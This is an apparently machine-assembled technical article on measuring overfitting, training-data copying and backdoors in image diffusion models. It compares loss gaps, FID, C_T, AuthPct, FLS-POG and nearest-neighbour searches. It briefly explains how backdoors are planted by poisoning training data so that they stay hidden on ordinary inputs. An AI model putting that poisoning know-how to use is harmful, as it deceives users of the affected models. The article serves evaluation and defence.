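# Measuring memorisation and backdoors in diffusion models without a held-out test set

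## How diffusion models are trained, and what a test set would have measured

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images by removing noise. Its developers add random noise to a large collection of pictures and train the network to predict the noise they added. To make a new picture, a user starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little of the predicted noise each time. Stable Diffusion, Imagen and DALL-E 2 all work this way.

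Good-looking samples are little help in judging whether a diffusion model has fitted its training images too closely, will reproduce some of them, or contains hidden behaviour that somebody planted. The standard check in most of machine learning is a held-out set of examples, which come from the same source as the training data but are used only for scoring. For diffusion models, a held-out set is often unavailable, and when there is one, it measures less than one might expect.

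### From image to noise and back

Most later work builds on the recipe of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. The noising half involves no learning. Take a training image $x_0$, written as a long list of pixel values, and a list $\varepsilon$ of Gaussian random numbers of the same length. The noisy image at step $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

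The constant $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, so the image fades into static. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps.

The network $\varepsilon_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights, receives the noisy image and the step number and outputs an estimate of the noise. Training minimises the denoising loss, the average squared error of that estimate:

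$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\varepsilon}\left[\,\lVert \varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

The training program picks an image and a random timestep, adds noise to the image, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error in the network's prediction of that noise. It repeats this millions of times. In some papers, the network predicts the clean image instead, which is nearly equivalent because either prediction can be calculated from the other.

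Generation runs backwards from step 1,000. At each step, the network estimates the noise and the sampler subtracts a scaled part of it. The sampler then adds a small amount of fresh noise, except at the last step. Large shapes appear first and details last. A different starting noise normally gives a different picture.

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) point out in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* that an image's loss depends on the step and on the noise, so an evaluator has to choose a step and should average over several draws of the noise.

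A stranger consequence is that perfect training would be a disaster. For a finite training set the minimum of the loss has an exact formula. Write the noisy image as $x = x_i + \sigma\varepsilon$, with $\sigma$ for the noise level. The best possible prediction of the clean image is then a weighted average of all the training images:

$$m_\sigma(x)=\sum_i w_i\,x_i, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

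As the noise shrinks, nearly all the weight moves to the closest training image, and generation ends at that image. Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* that this minimum of the training objective is unique and can produce only training data. A diffusion model can therefore make new pictures only if its network falls short of the minimum. How far short it falls depends a good deal on the amount of training data. When Dodson and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard research set of tiny photographs, 92.2% of its samples were near-copies by their criterion. A network trained on 50,000 images produced none in 256 samples.

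### Prompts and guidance

Many diffusion models take a condition $c$ as a further input: a class label such as "dog", or a text prompt that a separate language encoder has turned into numbers. To strengthen the effect of the condition, developers commonly use the method of Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training the program deletes the condition at random from some of the examples, so that one network learns to denoise both with a prompt and without. During generation the sampler computes both predictions and extrapolates from one past the other:

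$$\tilde\varepsilon = (1+w)\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - w\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

At $w=0$ this is ordinary conditional generation. Raising $w$ pushes the image further from what the network would have generated without a prompt, which Ho and Salimans found improves quality but reduces variety. Some papers number the scale differently. In the overview *Generative Models* (2026), a weight of 0 means the prompt is ignored, 1 is ordinary conditional generation, and only values above 1 push away from the unprompted prediction, so a "guidance of 3" in one paper may be a 2 in another.

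Prompts also affect copying. Ross, Kamkari and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* that a condition, such as a prompt, constrains the image. A very specific prompt leaves few ways for the image to vary, which makes the model more likely to reproduce a training image.

### What a classifier's evaluator has

If an image classifier labels 99% of its training photographs correctly and 80% of a held-out set, the 19-point difference is overfitting. Measuring a backdoor is nearly as easy once the trigger is known. The evaluator adds the trigger, such as a small coloured square, to held-out photographs and calculates the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share that the classifier then assigns to the attacker's chosen class.

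Both measurements rely on a right answer for each input, which image generation does not have. No particular picture is the correct response to "a photograph of a horse on the moon" and a given draw of noise, so no sample is simply wrong. Noise prediction does have a right answer, because the evaluator added the noise, so a held-out denoising loss is possible. But this loss scores the network on isolated steps, with noise added to real photographs, while the pictures users see come from a long chain of such steps. Backdoors are even harder to evaluate. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists targets that include a fixed image, a replaced object and an added style, so deciding whether the trigger worked means judging a picture.

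The classifier's evaluator also has unseen images from the right source, such as the 10,000 test images that come with CIFAR-10. A web crawl has no test set, so for Stable Diffusion somebody would have to find pictures that the same crawling and filtering would have gathered but that training did not use. Liang and You (2024), in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, looked for pre-trained models with public training data and a matching set of unseen images, and settled on three. For one of the three, they accepted comparison images from a slightly different source. With a worse match, a difference in loss may reflect subject matter or style rather than training.

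### Overfitting, memorisation, membership and backdoors

Overfitting means fitting the training data better than unseen data from the same distribution. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, measured it at each noise level as a relative gap between held-out and training error:

$$G(\sigma)=\frac{E_{\text{held-out}}(\sigma)}{E_{\text{training}}(\sigma)}-1$$

Here $E$ is the average squared error in recovering the clean image, so a gap of 0.1 means the error is 10% higher on held-out images. The gap grew with longer training, larger models and smaller datasets, and it was largest at intermediate noise. Very low noise is uninformative because the clean image is almost visible in the input, and very high noise is uninformative because the best guess is close to the average of the whole training set, whatever the original image was.

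A model memorises a training image when it stores the image in a way that lets it reproduce all or part of it. In pixel-level memorisation, the model reproduces the whole image almost exactly. Nasr and colleagues count an image as extracted if a procedure can recover a version within a set pixel distance of it without receiving the image as input. Under this strict test, a recognisable Stable Diffusion drawing of Barack Obama did not count because it did not closely match any training photograph. In reconstructive memorisation, the model copies objects or composition but the pixels differ. According to *SolidMark* (Kriplani, Pham and colleagues, 2025), neither kind has a precise mathematical definition. Researchers define them by choosing a distance, or a similarity score from a copy-detection network such as SSCD, and then a cut-off.

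An image is a member if it was in the training set and a non-member otherwise, regardless of what the model does with it. Membership inference is the attempt to work out from the model's behaviour whether an image is a member.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears when the input contains a trigger, which may be in the starting noise or the prompt. Attackers often create a backdoor by altering some of the training examples, and the share they alter is called the poisoning ratio. A backdoored model performs normally on ordinary inputs, so a held-out set of ordinary inputs won't reveal the backdoor, however large the set is.

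Many members (training images) leave a trace in the loss but never reappear in generated images. In Nasr and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, a membership attack identified about 71% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members, but roughly a million generated images contained copies of only 1,280 training images, 2.5% of the dataset. The two experiments used different models, each trained on half the data. Failing to reproduce a member does not prove that it cannot be reproduced, and Kriplani and colleagues warn that an image's absence from a batch of samples is weak evidence about what the weights contain.

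A model can also fit well on average and still copy training images. Ho and colleagues compared how compactly their CIFAR-10 models could encode training and test images. They found a gap of at most 0.03 bits per dimension (3.72 against 3.75 for the model with the best-looking samples) and concluded that the models were not overfitting. Ma, Li and colleagues (*An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models*, 2024) later trained a model following the same implementation and found copies of 99 training images in a million samples. Both findings can be true because 99 images out of 50,000 barely change an average. The developers of Imagen, a larger model, also wrote that they "do not find overfitting to be an issue", but Nasr and colleagues later recovered 23 training images using Imagen's 1,000 most duplicated prompts.

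Comparing the loss on training and held-out images would not detect memorisation of a picture that is duplicated across the web. Ross and colleagues distinguish memorisation caused by overfitting from memorisation caused by the data itself. Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa* is all over the web, so a model that has learned the web's distribution correctly will reproduce it when given the title. A held-out sample of the same web would contain the print too, so the loss would be low on both sets.

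A model can also overfit without visibly copying its training images. Kaiser and Kollmann's gap exists whether or not any given sample is a copy, and Dodson and colleagues say that the difference between training and test error is not a definitive measure of memorisation. Kaiser and Kollmann also cite work by Garnier-Brun and colleagues in which the samples moved closer to the training images while the test loss kept improving, though someone watching the test loss would expect the opposite.

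A backdoor is a deliberate case of memorisation when its target is a fixed image, because the model has to store that image. Other backdoors can work without copying any picture, for example by making the model draw a cat whenever a prompt containing the trigger asks for a dog.

### FID, AUC and TPR at 1% FPR

The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares two collections of images. A pre-trained classifier called Inception converts each image into a list of features, and the evaluator computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the features in the generated ($g$) and real ($r$) collections:

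$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_g-\mu_r\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_g+\Sigma_r-2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_r)^{1/2}\right)$$

FID compares generated images with a collection of real ones, and a lower score is better. The real collection is by convention the training set, so a model that only output its training set would score a perfect zero. NeurIPS's *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models Meta Review* (2020), a summary of the referees' concerns, records a reviewer's suspicion about the very low FID ("maybe some memorization ?") and a request for a figure against a test set. The conference version of the paper reports an FID of 3.17 against the training set and 5.24 against the test set. The difference is hard to interpret because FID tends to be higher on smaller collections, and the CIFAR-10 test set is a fifth the size of the training set.

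AUC and TPR at 1% FPR measure how well a detector works. A detector gives each case a number, and a higher number should mean "member", "copied" or "backdoored". AUC is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing at random gives an AUC of 0.5. Suppose three members score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three non-members score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The member scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

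TPR at 1% FPR is the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, meaning the share of positives that score above a threshold exceeded by only one negative in a hundred. A detector can do well on this measure even when its AUC is close to chance. For example, a detector tested on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members might place 100 of the members above everything else and rank the other 900 at random. Its AUC is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. At the threshold that admits ten non-members, it flags the 100 members and about nine others, for a TPR of 10.9%, about eleven times what guessing would give.

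A detector can also have a high AUC but miss most copied images at a low false-positive rate. Ma and colleagues used the plain denoising loss to separate their 99 copied images from 1,000 other training images. The AUC was 0.981, but the TPR at 1% FPR was 41.4%.

Even a 1% false positive rate is high when copied images are rare. Nasr and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with the captions of its 350,000 most duplicated training images and found 109 copied images. At that rate, a detector applied once per caption would have raised about 3,500 false alarms.

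### What the evaluator has access to

Every measurement in the later sections presupposes some kind of access, and results obtained with one kind often do not carry over to another.

| Access | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Samples only | Choose prompts and collect images, with no control over the starting noise |
| Model weights | Choose the noise, compute the loss of any image, inspect the network's internal signals |
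| Training data | Compare generated images with the originals, count duplicates |
| Control of training | Leave chosen images out, mark images before training, plant a backdoor with a known trigger |

Access to a model and access to its training data are separate. Nasr and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion using only samples, but they needed its public training set to confirm that the suspicious images were copies. A company may hold the weights of a model it downloaded and know almost nothing about its training data.

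Evaluators are in the strongest position when they control training, because they can create the missing held-out set themselves. Nasr and colleagues trained 16 CIFAR-10 models, each on a random half of the images, so each model's unseen half came from exactly the same distribution as its training half. Kriplani and colleagues gave each training image a grey border of random brightness. Image generation normally has no right answer to check against, but the border's shade provides one, and a model that has not stored the image can only guess it. Neither approach helps with a model that somebody else has already trained, and Nasr and colleagues estimate that training a single large model costs millions of dollars.

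## Scores computed over whole sets of images

Anyone training a diffusion model can hold out some images before training and track the denoising loss on both the held-out and the training images. If the held-out images are chosen at random, the only systematic difference between the two groups is that the network trained on one of them, so a lasting gap in the loss is overfitting.

### The gap between training and held-out loss

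In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained denoising networks on between one and 100,000 celebrity faces from the public CelebA dataset. The network trained on one image memorised it and denoised unseen faces poorly. As the training set grew, the error on training faces generally rose and the error on unseen faces fell. At 100,000 images, the two errors matched at every noise level.

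A model can have the same average loss on training and held-out images and still copy some training images, like the 99 that Ma and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. Even if its loss on those 99 were zero, and its loss on the rest of the training set were the same as on unseen images, its average training loss would be only 0.2% below the held-out loss. If the loss of individual images varies by about half its average, the random choice of 10,000 held-out images shifts the held-out average by about 0.5%, which is more than the gap. The loss gap is therefore very weak evidence about whether a model has copied a few images, though it is good evidence about how the model handles a typical training image.

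### Two models trained on separate images

In a more demanding test, Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of faces, with no image in common, and generated images from both using the same starting noise. If the generated images depend on which faces a network was trained on, the two outputs should differ.

With up to 100 training images, each network produced near-copies of its own training faces. With 1,000, the outputs still resembled particular training images but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks turned the same noise into nearly the same face, which no longer resembled anything in either training set. Kadkhodaie and colleagues reasonably consider this much stronger evidence of generalisation than matching average losses, since two networks with no training images in common could hardly produce the same picture by copying.

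Agreement doesn't show that the networks have learned the true distribution, since two networks of the same design can make the same mistakes. Kadkhodaie and colleagues removed duplicates from their face images, but in an unfiltered web crawl, copies of a much-duplicated picture would end up in both halves. Both networks could then store it, and their agreement would look like generalisation. The test also needs two training runs, and each network trains on only half the data, so it is more prone to memorise than the model the developer wants to release.

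### When copying begins

A model may start copying its training images only late in training. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) tracked networks as they trained on small greyscale CelebA faces, using training sets of 128 to 32,768 images and 2,048 held-out images. At intervals they generated 10,000 samples and counted a sample as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

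Image quality, measured by FID, stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. The model began producing copies of training images later, after about 300 steps per training image, or roughly 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and 3 million for 10,000. In between, the model makes good new pictures, and this period gets longer as the dataset grows.

The figure of 300 is specific to this setup. With 512 images in each step, the network saw every face about 150,000 times before it began copying. Bonnaire and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, while most developers of diffusion models use a faster optimiser called Adam. In a smaller test on synthetic data, training with Adam went through the same two stages in far fewer steps. Larger networks also reached both stages sooner. In other setups, the number of steps before copying begins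 should still grow in proportion to the number of training images.

Larger datasets delay copying, and not simply because the network sees each image less often. When Bonnaire and colleagues used every training image in every step, so that all networks had seen each of their images equally often at any given step, larger datasets still delayed copying.

Training and held-out loss were almost indistinguishable at first, then separated, always some time before copies of training images appeared. Bonnaire and colleagues explain the lag by the extra training a network needs before it has overfitted enough to reproduce whole images. A developer with a good held-out set can therefore use a widening gap between the two losses as an early warning of widespread copying.

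*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) reports the same proportionality on CIFAR-10, with 2,048 to 16,384 training images, and says that Favero and colleagues found it independently in 2025. Marion and Wu dated the onset of memorisation from the point where the two losses diverge. Given the lag that Bonnaire and colleagues reported, this onset probably comes somewhat before the first copies appear.

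Marion and Wu think big models rarely memorise largely because, on a large dataset, training would have to run for longer than any reasonable budget allows. That seems right for the typical image, but it doesn't cover the heavily duplicated pictures that Carlini, Nasr and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion. A picture that occurs hundreds of times in a crawl has hundreds of times the weight in the training loss.

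Stopping training in time also requires a held-out set that resembles the training data. Sterling, Bugallo and Tirer (2026), in *Reducing Diffusion Model Memorization with Higher Order Langevin Dynamics*, point out that a biased held-out set makes it hard to judge when to stop. They instead changed the diffusion process by adding auxiliary variables that behave like the image's velocity and acceleration. On CelebA and CIFAR-10, the models then began copying training images later and did so less often, with similar FID.

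### Why FID rewards copying

Many evaluators have only generated images and some real ones to compare them with, and they usually use FID. A model that replays its training set gets a perfect FID against that set, and it can also score well against a test set. Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Feature Likelihood Divergence* with "copycat", a hypothetical CIFAR-10 model that only outputs training images. Copycat's FID against the test images was better than that of the best real generators.

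In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) computed the Fréchet distance using features from DINOv2, a network trained on 142 million images without labels, instead of Inception. The distance between CIFAR-10's training and test images was 31, while the best of 13 generators was 142 away from the training images. Real photographs resemble other real photographs more than any of these generators' output does, so a generator that copied its training images would score well even against the test images.

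Marion and Wu found that FID against the training images and FID against the test images stayed close to each other throughout training, even as the model went from making new images to copying. In their CIFAR-10 runs, FID also got worse for a while and then recovered on both sets, so a bend in the FID curve doesn't indicate copying either. When Jiralerspong and colleagues subtracted one FID from the other, the difference generally moved in the right direction as they mixed in copied images, but it was small and oscillated.

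### How C_T, AuthPct and FLS-POG work

Three scores are meant to do better. Each converts images into features with a pre-trained network, then measures how close the generated images are to the training images.

Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, introduced the C_T score. The idea is that a generated image should be no closer to the training set than a fresh real image is. The calculation needs a training set, $n$ held-out images and $m$ generated ones:

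1. Find the distance from each held-out image to its nearest training image, and do the same for each generated image.
2. Compare every generated image with every held-out image, and count the pairs in which the generated one is farther from the training set. Call the count $U$.
3. If the model matches the real distribution, $U$ should be about half of the $mn$ pairs. Express the deviation in standard units:

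$$Z=\frac{U-mn/2}{\sqrt{mn(m+n+1)/12}}$$

4. Do this separately in several regions of the feature space, leaving out regions with too few generated images. C_T is the average of the $Z$ values, weighted by the share of held-out images in each region.

A strongly negative score indicates copying, and a strongly positive one indicates that the generated images are too far from the real ones, which Meehan and colleagues call underfitting. The regions matter because a model can copy in one and underfit in another. In one model of handwritten digits, Meehan and colleagues found a region with $Z=-8.54$ and another with $Z=+3.30$.

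The size of the C_T score depends on the number of images as well as the amount of copying, so scores from samples of different sizes are not comparable. For example, if the generated image is farther away in 45% of the pairs in a single region, $Z$ is about −3.9 with 1,000 held-out and 1,000 generated images, and about −12.2 with 10,000 of each.

AuthPct, the percentage of generated images that count as authentic, comes from *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues, 2021) and needs no held-out images. For each generated image, the evaluator finds the nearest training image, then finds that training image's own nearest neighbour in the training set. The generated image counts as inauthentic if it is closer to the training image than that neighbour is.

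Alaa and colleagues derive the rule from a model in which each output is, with some fixed probability, a training example with a very small amount of noise added, and otherwise a new sample. A noisy copy will almost always be closer to its original than any other training example is, so the rule catches close copies. Their argument that it does not also flag new samples assumes that these will rarely fall so close to a training example when the training set is large.

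FLS-POG is the percentage of overfit Gaussians in the feature likelihood score, which Jiralerspong and colleagues have since renamed feature likelihood divergence. They place a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution on each generated image $g_j$ in feature space and add them up to estimate how likely the model is to produce an image with features $x$:

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathcal{N}\!\left(x \mid g_j,\ \sigma_j^2 I\right)$$

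They then choose the widths $\sigma_j$ that make the training images as likely as possible. If $g_j$ is almost identical to a training image, the best width is close to zero, which gives that training image a very high likelihood and everything else almost none. Stein and colleagues define FLS-POG as the share of generated images for which the likelihood is higher on the training images than on held-out ones. It therefore needs held-out data, as C_T does.

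### New images that count as inauthentic

AuthPct can count a generated point as inauthentic even when it is not a copy of a training point. Suppose the training set is three points on a line, at 0, 10 and 11, and the model generates a point at 4. The nearest training point is 0, at a distance of 4, and the nearest other training point to 0 is 10 away. Since 4 is less than 10, AuthPct counts the generated point as inauthentic.

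This happens all the time. A generated image is inauthentic exactly when it and its nearest training image are each other's nearest neighbours, and that is common among points that have nothing to do with each other. For points scattered evenly over a plane, the probability works out at

$$\frac{\pi}{4\pi/3+\sqrt{3}/2}\approx 0.62$$

A perfect generator of such points would have an AuthPct of about 38.

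Stein and colleagues got a similar result by experiment. They drew 1,000 training points and 1,000 test points from a distribution made of five clusters in a plane, then scored several artificial "models" of 1,000 points each. One was perfect: it drew fresh points from the same distribution. Its AuthPct was 41.2, so 588 of its 1,000 new points counted as inauthentic. The other models had known faults:

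| Score | Held-out data needed | Fresh points | Cluster centres only | Training points replayed | Clusters 4.5 times too wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuthPct | No | 41.2 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 77.3 |
| C_T | Yes | −0.23 | −16.14 | −25.26 | 18.42 |
| FLS-POG | Yes | 60.1 | 60.0 | 89.7 | 55.2 |

AuthPct was highest for the model with the worst fit, because its points were scattered far from everything. The perfect model had a C_T score near zero, as it should, but a model that only produced the five cluster centres scored −16, well into the range meant to indicate copying. The centres lie where the training points are densest, so they are closer to a training point than a typical fresh point is, even though they are not copies. Stein and colleagues call this fault "mode shrinkage". FLS-POG separated the replayed points from the rest here, though its baseline for a perfect model was 60 rather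 than 50.

AuthPct also counts real photographs as inauthentic. The CIFAR-10 test images got 72.2 when scored as if a model had generated them, so 28% counted as inauthentic. All 13 generators that Stein and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 scored higher, between 76.7 and 94.0. This is more likely because generated images tend to lie a little away from real ones than because they are more original than photographs the models had never seen. If so, a model can improve its AuthPct by being less realistic.

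### Swapping the training set for unseen images

These figures come from a much larger study by Stein and colleagues, who assembled images from 41 generative models, including diffusion models and generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator. Thirteen models had trained on CIFAR-10, eleven on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories), nine on the face collection FFHQ and eight on photographs of bedrooms. The researchers computed 17 scores, using 100,000 images per model except for eight models, for which they used publicly available sets of 50,000.

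More than 1,000 paid participants made 207,000 judgements of whether a single image was real or generated. No existing score agreed closely with these judgements across the datasets. Images from diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the four datasets and roughly tied with those from GANs on faces, yet FID often ranked GANs higher. Switching from Inception to DINOv2 features removed most of the disagreement.

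To check whether the models that did best with the new features were simply copying, Stein and colleagues searched each set of images for near-copies of training images, using a pixel distance adjusted for how closely packed the nearby images are. Most of the CIFAR-10 models produced exact copies. On the other three datasets, they found no conclusive case of pixel-level memorisation, but they did find some reconstructive memorisation on ImageNet and the bedroom dataset.

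Across the CIFAR-10 models, C_T tended to fall as the number of counted copies rose with most feature networks, while AuthPct and FLS-POG showed no consistent pattern. But the C_T values were misleading. With DINOv2 features, all 13 models scored between +43 and +69, which is supposed to indicate severe underfitting and no copying.

Stein and colleagues recalculated AuthPct and C_T for the CIFAR-10 models with the test set in place of the training set. (C_T already uses the test set as held-out data, so they split it in two.) None of the models had trained on the test images, so if the scores measured copying, they should have differed much less between models. But the new scores closely followed the old ones, so the differences must have come mainly from something other than copying. They suggest mode shrinkage for C_T and realism for AuthPct.

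CIFAR-10's test set contains some near-duplicates of training images, so a few copies could have remained after the swap. But the five-cluster experiment had no such overlap, and both scores went wrong there too.

Stein and colleagues left FLS-POG out of the swap check. They say the score doesn't use the training set, which contradicts their own definition of it. Their results table also gives negative values for some models, which a percentage cannot have, so the software probably reports a difference from some baseline. The case against FLS-POG therefore rests on its weak relation to the counted copies.

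Stein and colleagues also sampled one ImageNet diffusion model, DiT-XL-2, at two strengths of classifier-free guidance. At ordinary guidance, its C_T was +34 and its AuthPct was 85. At strong guidance, which makes the images in each category much more alike, C_T fell to −43 and AuthPct to 61. The weights were the same, and the search found no conclusive pixel-level copies at either setting. Strong guidance might bring out some additional, less exact copying, but the obvious loss of variety is enough to explain the lower scores.

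### When the scores do respond to copying

C_T and AuthPct can detect copying. Stein and colleagues showed this with a variational autoencoder, a generator that can encode an image in layers of detail and decode it again. Theirs had 62 layers and was trained on 63,000 faces. For each generated image, they took the first layers from the encoding of a training face and used the model to generate the rest. Taking no layers gave an ordinary sample, while taking 41 gave a close reproduction of the face. They tried eight different numbers of layers, generated 30,000 images with each, and used 7,000 other faces as held-out data.

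AuthPct fell from nearly 100 to 20 as the depth increased. C_T was positive at depths below 15 and increasingly negative at greater depths. FLS-POG rose, as it should, but so slightly that it barely distinguished close reproductions.

Unlike the samples from the CIFAR-10 models, every image in this experiment came from a training face. An ordinary model copies in only a fraction of its samples, so a score averaged over all of them mostly reflects how realistic and varied the other samples are.

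Jiralerspong and colleagues tested partial copying by replacing a growing share of a good CIFAR-10 model's samples with copies of training images, sometimes blurred, cropped or otherwise altered. C_T detected the copying except under the heaviest alterations, but only once copies made up a significant proportion of the images. AuthPct fell, but never low enough to classify any of the sets as overfit. Only Jiralerspong and colleagues' own measure, the difference between the feature likelihood divergence on training and test images, worked under every alteration. This measure is different from FLS-POG. Because its inventors also designed the test, the result needs independent confirmation.

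### A repaired C_T

Stein and colleagues traced part of C_T's problem to a lack of symmetry. The original score tests whether generated images are closer to the training set than held-out images are, so anything that pulls generated images towards crowded regions looks like copying. Their modified version swaps the roles of the training and generated images. It measures the distance from each training image and each held-out image to the nearest generated image, then compares the two sets of distances. If a model only produces cluster centres, its images are then equally close to the training and held-out sets.

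In the five-cluster experiment, this change brought the score for cluster centres from −16.14 to −0.86, while replayed training points still scored −16.71. Strong guidance also affected the score much less, moving DiT-XL-2 from −3.3 to −5.2 instead of from +34 to −43. Across the feature networks, the modified score tracked the number of copies counted on CIFAR-10 better than the other three scores.

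It was still a poor detector of copying. With DINOv2 features, the 13 CIFAR-10 models scored between −1.56 and 0.56, close to the zero expected of a model that copies nothing, although most had produced exact copies. With Inception features, the scores showed no pattern.

Two later studies kept the original direction of comparison, so they share its weakness with mode shrinkage. *Embedding Space Selection for Detecting Memorization and Fingerprinting in Generative Models* (2024) compares C_T scores across different feature networks, and *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025) applies the test to generated 3D shapes without dividing the space into regions. Stein and colleagues themselves advise against relying on any of these scores. They recommend searching for the copied images directly, although this is laborious and needs tuning by hand for each dataset.

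## Searching the training set for copies

A direct search for copied images has four steps:

1. Generate a large number of images.
2. Find the nearest training image to each one.
3. Count the generated image as a copy if the two are close enough.
4. Report how much copying there was.

The search needs the training set but no held-out set. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes the need for the training set in the best-known search on CIFAR-10.

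The last step can measure either the share of generated images that are copies or the number of different training images that the model copied. If 1,000 of 10,000 samples copy the same training photograph and the rest copy nothing, the share is 10% but the number of copied training images is one. Many comparisons between papers mix up the two measures. *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models via Basin Geometry* (2026) reports the share and warns that it does not count distinct images.

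Most of the difficulty is in step 3, because somebody has to decide what "close enough" means.

### Four measures of closeness

The simplest measure is the pixel distance. For two images $a$ and $b$, each with $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1, it is

$$\ell_2(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

Identical images have a distance of 0. Nasr and colleagues note that saving an image as a medium-quality JPEG puts it about 0.02 from the original. For Stable Diffusion, they counted a generated image as a copy if it was within 0.15 of a training image.

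On CIFAR-10, even a strict distance cut-off of 0.05 selected almost only blue skies and green landscapes. One generated sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image, but it was about as close to many other training images with a blue sky. A genuine copy was 0.07 from its original and more than 0.2 from almost every other training image. Any cut-off high enough to include the copy would therefore also include the sky.

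Nasr and colleagues therefore calibrated the distance by the neighbourhood. Let $\hat x$ be the generated image, $x$ its nearest training image and $S$ the set of the $n$ training images closest to $\hat x$:

$$\ell_{\text{cal}}(\hat x,x)=\frac{\ell_2(\hat x,x)}{\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{y\in S}\ell_2(\hat x,y)}$$

They used $\alpha=0.5$ and $n=50$, so a score of 1 means that the nearest image is half as far away as the nearest 50 are on average. If the other 49 neighbours of the genuine copy were all at 0.2, it would score about 0.7. A sky with 50 neighbours at around 0.06 would score about 2.

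The ratio rule is a shortcut to the same idea. It uses only the distances $d_1$ and $d_2$ to the nearest and second-nearest training images, and counts a copy when

$$\frac{d_1}{d_2}<\frac{1}{3}$$

*On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2023) takes this rule from *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize when They Fail to Memorize* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues). Gu and colleagues say that a threshold of one third agrees well with what people perceive as a copy. Bonnaire and colleagues used the same rule to determine when copying begins.

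The threshold of one third is a convention that not every paper follows. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) does not fix a threshold, and it compares squared distances, so one ninth there is equivalent to the usual one third. *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* (2026), which studies a close relative of diffusion models, counts an image as a copy when $1.82\,d_1<d_2$, meaning a ratio below about 0.55. An image with distances of 2 and 4 is a copy under that rule but not under the usual one. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026) acknowledges that comparable thresholds are hard to choose for different models.

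The fourth measure gives up on pixels. SSCD is a network $E$ that turns an image into a list of numbers, and its developers trained it to give nearly the same list to an image and an altered version of it. The similarity of two images is the dot product of their lists, each scaled to length 1:

$$s(\hat x,x)=\langle E(\hat x),E(x)\rangle$$

A higher SSCD score means a closer match, up to a maximum of 1. Researchers commonly treat a score above 0.5 as a probable copy and one above 0.7 as a copy of the whole image. They use SSCD mostly for reconstructive memorisation because it tolerates cropping, recolouring and small shifts, whereas the three pixel-based measures suit pixel-level memorisation.

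### How duplicates hide copies

Suppose a generated image is at distance 2 from its nearest training image and 9 from the second nearest. The ratio of the two distances is 0.22, so the generated image counts as a copy. Now suppose the training set also contains a slightly different version of that nearest image, at distance 2.1. The generated image is still at distance 2 from the first version, but the ratio is now 0.95, so it no longer counts as a copy.

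*Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions* describes this failure in ImageNet, which contains many duplicates. Before searching, the paper removes every training image within a set distance of another. This works, but it adds another threshold to choose.

This failure matters because a picture that occurs many times is more likely to be memorised, so the ratio rule is worst at detecting copies where copying is most likely. The clearest evidence comes from *From Modes to Memories* (2026), which trained a CIFAR-10 model with 64 of the training images repeated between 2 and 800 times, and compared it with a model trained on the same data without the repeats. The memorisation score was computed from the network itself. In the first model, the median score was about 0.14 both for unseen images and for training images that occurred once, but between 1.04 and 1.43 for images that occurred eight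 times or more. Those same images scored between 0.12 and 0.27 in the second model, so the repetition caused the high scores, not anything about the pictures. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 model with some duplicated images memorised those and still produced new images based on the rest.

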